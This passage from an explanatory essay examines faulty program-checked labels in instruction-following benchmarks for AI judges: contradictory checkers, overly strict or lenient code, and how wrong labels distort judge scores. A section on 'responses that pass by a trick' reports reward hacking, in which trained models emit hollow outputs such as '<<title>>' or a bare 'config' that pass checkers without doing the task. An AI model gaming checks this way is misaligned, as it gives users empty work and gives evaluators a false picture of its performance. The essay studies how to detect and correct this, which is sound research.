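| The constraints contradict each other | 6 | repeat a request that contains commas, but use no commas |
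| The checker's settings contradict the prompt | 5 | the prompt wants at least six o's, the checker fewer than six |
| The checker is stricter than the prompt | 5 | "at least 5 sections", checked as exactly five |
| The prompt allows only one language but needs words from another | 3 | a joke in Swahili only that includes "thursday" |
| Typo | 1 | "6 asterisk symbols", followed by seven |

The missing word "English" matters little, because nearly every model would answer an English prompt in English. That leaves 20 prompts, or 3.7%, with a more serious fault.

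Not all of these would spoil a test of judges, since a prompt that no response can pass produces no pairs. The contradictory settings do the most damage, because the checker would label a response with two o's better than one with eight, and the test would mark a judge wrong for reading the prompt correctly. A checker that is only too strict may label one response better when both obey the prompt.

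Pyatkin and colleagues give no error rate for IFBench's checkers, some of which test properties that are harder for a program to measure than those in IFEval. One constraint requires words with odd and even numbers of syllables to alternate, but English speakers disagree about whether "fire" has one syllable or two. Another requires a minimum number of people's names, so the program has to classify "Paris" as a person or a place. A third requires an exact count of numbers, so the result can depend on whether the word "two" counts as a number.

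*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) compares checkers with human verdicts on a different set of constraints. The researchers labelled 15 to 31 responses by hand for each checker, without looking at the checker's verdicts. They found and fixed one bug, which had counted the opening line of a code block as a short title. After that, 18 of the 19 checkers matched every hand label. The other, which checks for at least two named sources, wrongly rejected three of 15 responses. These results are encouraging, but the samples are small. A checker that is wrong 10% of the time would still have a one-in-five chance of getting all 15 responses right.

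Checkers for mathematics also tend to be too strict. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based maths checkers accept are correct, but the checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. Many of these rejections are caused by differences in notation and formatting, like the apostrophe in the bread example.

*Veritas* (2026) audited the checkers for 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents. These checkers average about 500 lines of code, which leaves far more room for mistakes than a function that counts words. For 27 of the tasks, the researchers confirmed that the checker accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one. They searched for results that would fool each checker, so this figure isn't an error rate on ordinary responses. Across the benchmarks they audited, most faults made a checker too lenient. One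 checker was supposed to penalise an agent for listing the wrong genes but ignored those genes in its calculation.

### Responses that pass by a trick

Some responses pass without doing the task, even though the checker works as its author intended. *IFDECORATOR* describes a prompt that asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets, "like `<<title>>`". A model can return `<<title>>` itself, which has the brackets but isn't a title. Other tricks include copying section markers, filling a list with dummy entries and repeating a letter to reach a required count. In one case, a model had to identify the sentiment of a restaurant review, in capitals and with some text in italics. Its whole response was "IT IS \*ITALIC TEXT\* OF \*TEXT\* IS SO \*TEXT\* OF THE DAY".

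IFDecorator measured how often models satisfy a checker without serving the purpose of the request, using trap prompts written to invite such tricks. When a small model was trained with only the checkers' verdicts as its reward, its rate of tricks on these prompts peaked at 66%. Adding a second condition, that a language model had to find that the response served the request's purpose, reduced the rate from 14.5% to 7.6%. A version trained without this condition scored 90.0% on IFEval despite a high rate of tricks, so the IFEval score did not reveal the problem. Ordinary prompts would presumably produce fewer tricks.

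In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in ordinary IFBench prompts and in leading models. IFBench's checkers decided whether each response met the constraints. Then three AI judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated from 1 to 10 how well it answered the request with the constraints removed. A response that passes the checker but gets a very low rating has probably met the constraints without serving the request.

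In one extreme example, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a full explanation when the prompt had no constraint, and the judges rated it 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the checker but got a rating of 2.00.

A pair built from such responses can have a plainly wrong label. One prompt was to define preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. A small model defined all four terms but left out the "!?!?", so its response failed the check. After training on the checkers' verdicts, the same model wrote only "!?!? preludes !?!? caprichos !?!? romances !?!? ballads", which passed. A program would label the second response as the better one, although it defines none of the terms. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the first response 5 and the second 1.

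Constraints that only forbid something are especially easy to meet this way, because a nearly empty response can't break them. Another prompt was a question about what a piece of code does, with an instruction not to repeat any word more than five times. The trained model answered "config" and passed the check.

Yoon and colleagues' results suggest that hollow responses that pass the check are a widespread problem. Among leading models, those that met more constraints tended to get lower ratings, and adding a constraint to a request lowered ratings most for the models that met the most constraints. The study reports average ratings, not the share of passing responses that are hollow, so it doesn't give an error rate for the labels.

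Part of this decline is legitimate. Some IFBench constraints require the model to repeat the request without answering it, or to output one given sentence and ignore everything else. A response that obeys such a constraint deserves a low rating as an answer to the request. The judges also had to reward depth, which counts against responses that a constraint kept short.

Yoon and colleagues' training experiments give clearer evidence. They trained small models in five setups, using as the reward either the checkers' verdicts alone or those verdicts with a correction meant to discourage hollow responses. The table shows averages on IFBench. The last two columns compare each model's ratings before and after training on prompts where the trained model passed.

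| Reward | Constraint score | Rating | Rating change, failed before | Rating change, passed before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 27.0 | 4.51 | – | – |
| Checkers alone | 44.9 | 2.96 | −2.05 | −1.26 |
| Checkers with correction | 34.6 | 4.59 | −0.28 | +0.01 |

The last column is the most informative because it covers prompts where the original model had already met the constraints. A checker gives both models' answers the same mark on these prompts, yet the trained model's answers were worse. The constraints can't explain that, so the trained model had evidently learned that the rest of the answer didn't matter.

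The correction uses a second number that a program can calculate. It is the average log-likelihood of a response y under the original model π, given the request x without its constraints:

$$\text{average log-likelihood} = \frac{\log \pi(y \mid x)}{n}$$

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the original model would write exactly the response y to the request x, and n is the number of tokens in the response. A value close to zero means that the response is a likely one for the original model to give. For a question about relativistic speed, one model's original response had a value of −1.25, and its nearly empty response after training on the checkers alone had a value of −5.05. The correction adds a small bonus if a response meets at least one constraint and its value falls within a normal range for that request.

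A test builder could use the same number to find suspicious labels, by calculating it for every passing response and having people read the outliers. Yoon and colleagues didn't try this. The number couldn't fully replace human readers, because very predictable text can be empty. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded a model directly for high likelihood, its responses grew from an average of 485 tokens to 1,677 and became repetitive, and its average rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

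Hollow responses are probably less common in older tests of judges. PPE's responses, for example, come from four models released by 2024. A developer who built a similar test today with a model trained heavily on checkable constraints would have more reason to worry about hollow responses.

### Responses that obey but are worse

An honest attempt to follow a constraint can also make a response worse. Pyatkin and colleagues mention a request for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word more than once. A recipe that follows this rule can use "add", "the" and "mascarpone" only once each. One that breaks it will be easier to cook from, and many people would prefer it.

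Here the checker's label is right if the judge is asked which response follows the constraint, but debatable if the judge is asked which response is better.

Test builders can choose pairs in which the conflict is small. Pyatkin and colleagues checked samples of IFBench by hand to avoid prompts where a model could satisfy the request or the constraint but not both. RewardBench 2 takes all four responses from one model for a similar reason. Human review can remove more doubtful cases, perhaps many, since Wen and colleagues' annotators kept only 71.2% of the candidate preferences for IF-RewardBench.

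Su and colleagues avoid the conflict in their own test by labelling whether a single response met its instruction, rather than which of two responses is preferred. They had tried to test their system on LLMBar but found the benchmark unreliable for their purpose, because a preference for one response doesn't show that the response followed the instruction. LLMBar's labels come from people, so this objection applies to preference pairs in general, not just to those labelled by a program. If an instruction sets a limit of 40 words, a 38-word answer meets it whether the writing is dull or brilliant, so the quality of the writing can't make the label wrong.

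### What wrong labels do to a judge's score

Suppose that a fraction e of the pairs in a test have the worse response labelled as better, and that these errors have nothing to do with the judge's choices. The judge picks the better response with probability a. It gets a point if both it and the label are right, or if both are wrong:

$$\text{score} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e)$$

With e = 5%, a perfect judge scores 95%. The table shows how other judges would score.

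| True accuracy | 5% of labels wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 90% | 86% | 82% | 74% |
| 80% | 77% | 74% | 68% |
| 60% | 59% | 58% | 56% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Wrong labels lower a strong judge's score by several points but barely change a weak judge's. The best judge on PPE's IFEval pairs scored 64%. If 5% of those labels were wrong, its true accuracy would be (0.64 − 0.05) / 0.9, or about 66%. Label errors of this size therefore can't explain why judges did so badly in 2024. They matter more for the best judges of 2026, whose scores are closer to the maximum.

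The true value of e is uncertain. The audit of IFEval suggests that misreading affects a few percent of prompts at most. Land and Bikel flagged 21% of RewardBench 2's Precise IF items as probably mislabelled, but besides checker errors, their method can flag items where the obedient response is worse.

If both responses in a pair obey the constraint, neither is the right choice, and a judge has an even chance of matching the label. If a fraction t of pairs are like this, the score is a(1 − t) + t/2. This is the formula above with e = t/2, so a checker that is too strict lowers the score half as much as one that reverses its labels on the same fraction of pairs. If 5% of pairs are like this, a perfect judge would score 97.5%.

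This calculation's weakest assumption is that label errors are independent of the judge. Suppose two judges each get 80% of the correctly labelled pairs right. In the other 5% of pairs, where the label favours a hollow response, one judge always rejects that response and the other always chooses it. Their true accuracies are 81% and 76%, but their scores are 76% and 81%, so the test ranks them in the wrong order. A judge that can run code has a similar unearned advantage if its code splits "doesn't" into two words, as the test's checker does, and it can even score above the supposed ceiling.

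Errors also cluster, because one bad checker affects every response to its prompt. *Checking the Checkers* cites a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures across eight attempts at the same problem, although the problem's difficulty may explain part of this. Clustering doesn't change the average score in the formula, but it makes the errors' effect on a particular test's score harder to predict. PPE draws five pairs from each prompt, so a single contradictory setting could reverse all five labels.

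### Can better code fix the labels?

People who favour automatic labels can reply that human labels are sometimes wrong too. The two people who checked LLMBar's adversarial pairs probably each got about 3% of them wrong. IFEval's rate of serious faults is similar, and its checkers cost far less than human annotators and don't depend on an annotator's taste.

A fault in code is also easier to correct than a fault in human judgement. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* fixed its title checker and then scored the saved responses again. If annotators had misunderstood the rule, people would have had to reread every response. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a faulty JSON checker accepted 87% of 500 wrong outputs because it looked for the required fields without properly checking their contents. A strict version accepted none. Because the experiment used only wrong outputs, it can't show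 whether the strict version would also reject correct ones.

This is a good defence against misreading if somebody looks for the faults, but it doesn't work against tricks. A programmer can ban the literal text `<<title>>`, but no short program can recognise every title that says nothing. Most checks that catch hollow responses rely on a language model, as IFDecorator's does. A test that filters its labels with a language model inherits some of that model's mistakes and is no longer independent of AI judges. That may be acceptable in a test of constraints, since judges are usually better at noticing that a response misses the point than at counting its words.

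When one response follows the constraint but is otherwise worse, better code can't settle which response should win, because the program has already checked the constraint correctly. The test builder has to decide what the judge should value and say so in the prompt, or ask the judge only whether each response follows the constraint.

Reading a sample of the pairs would reveal all of these problems and cost little. Checking 100 random pairs would cost about $500 at the roughly $2.50 per response that Wen and colleagues paid. If five of the labels were wrong, the test builder could estimate the error rate at 5%, plus or minus about four points, and publish the ceiling along with the scores.
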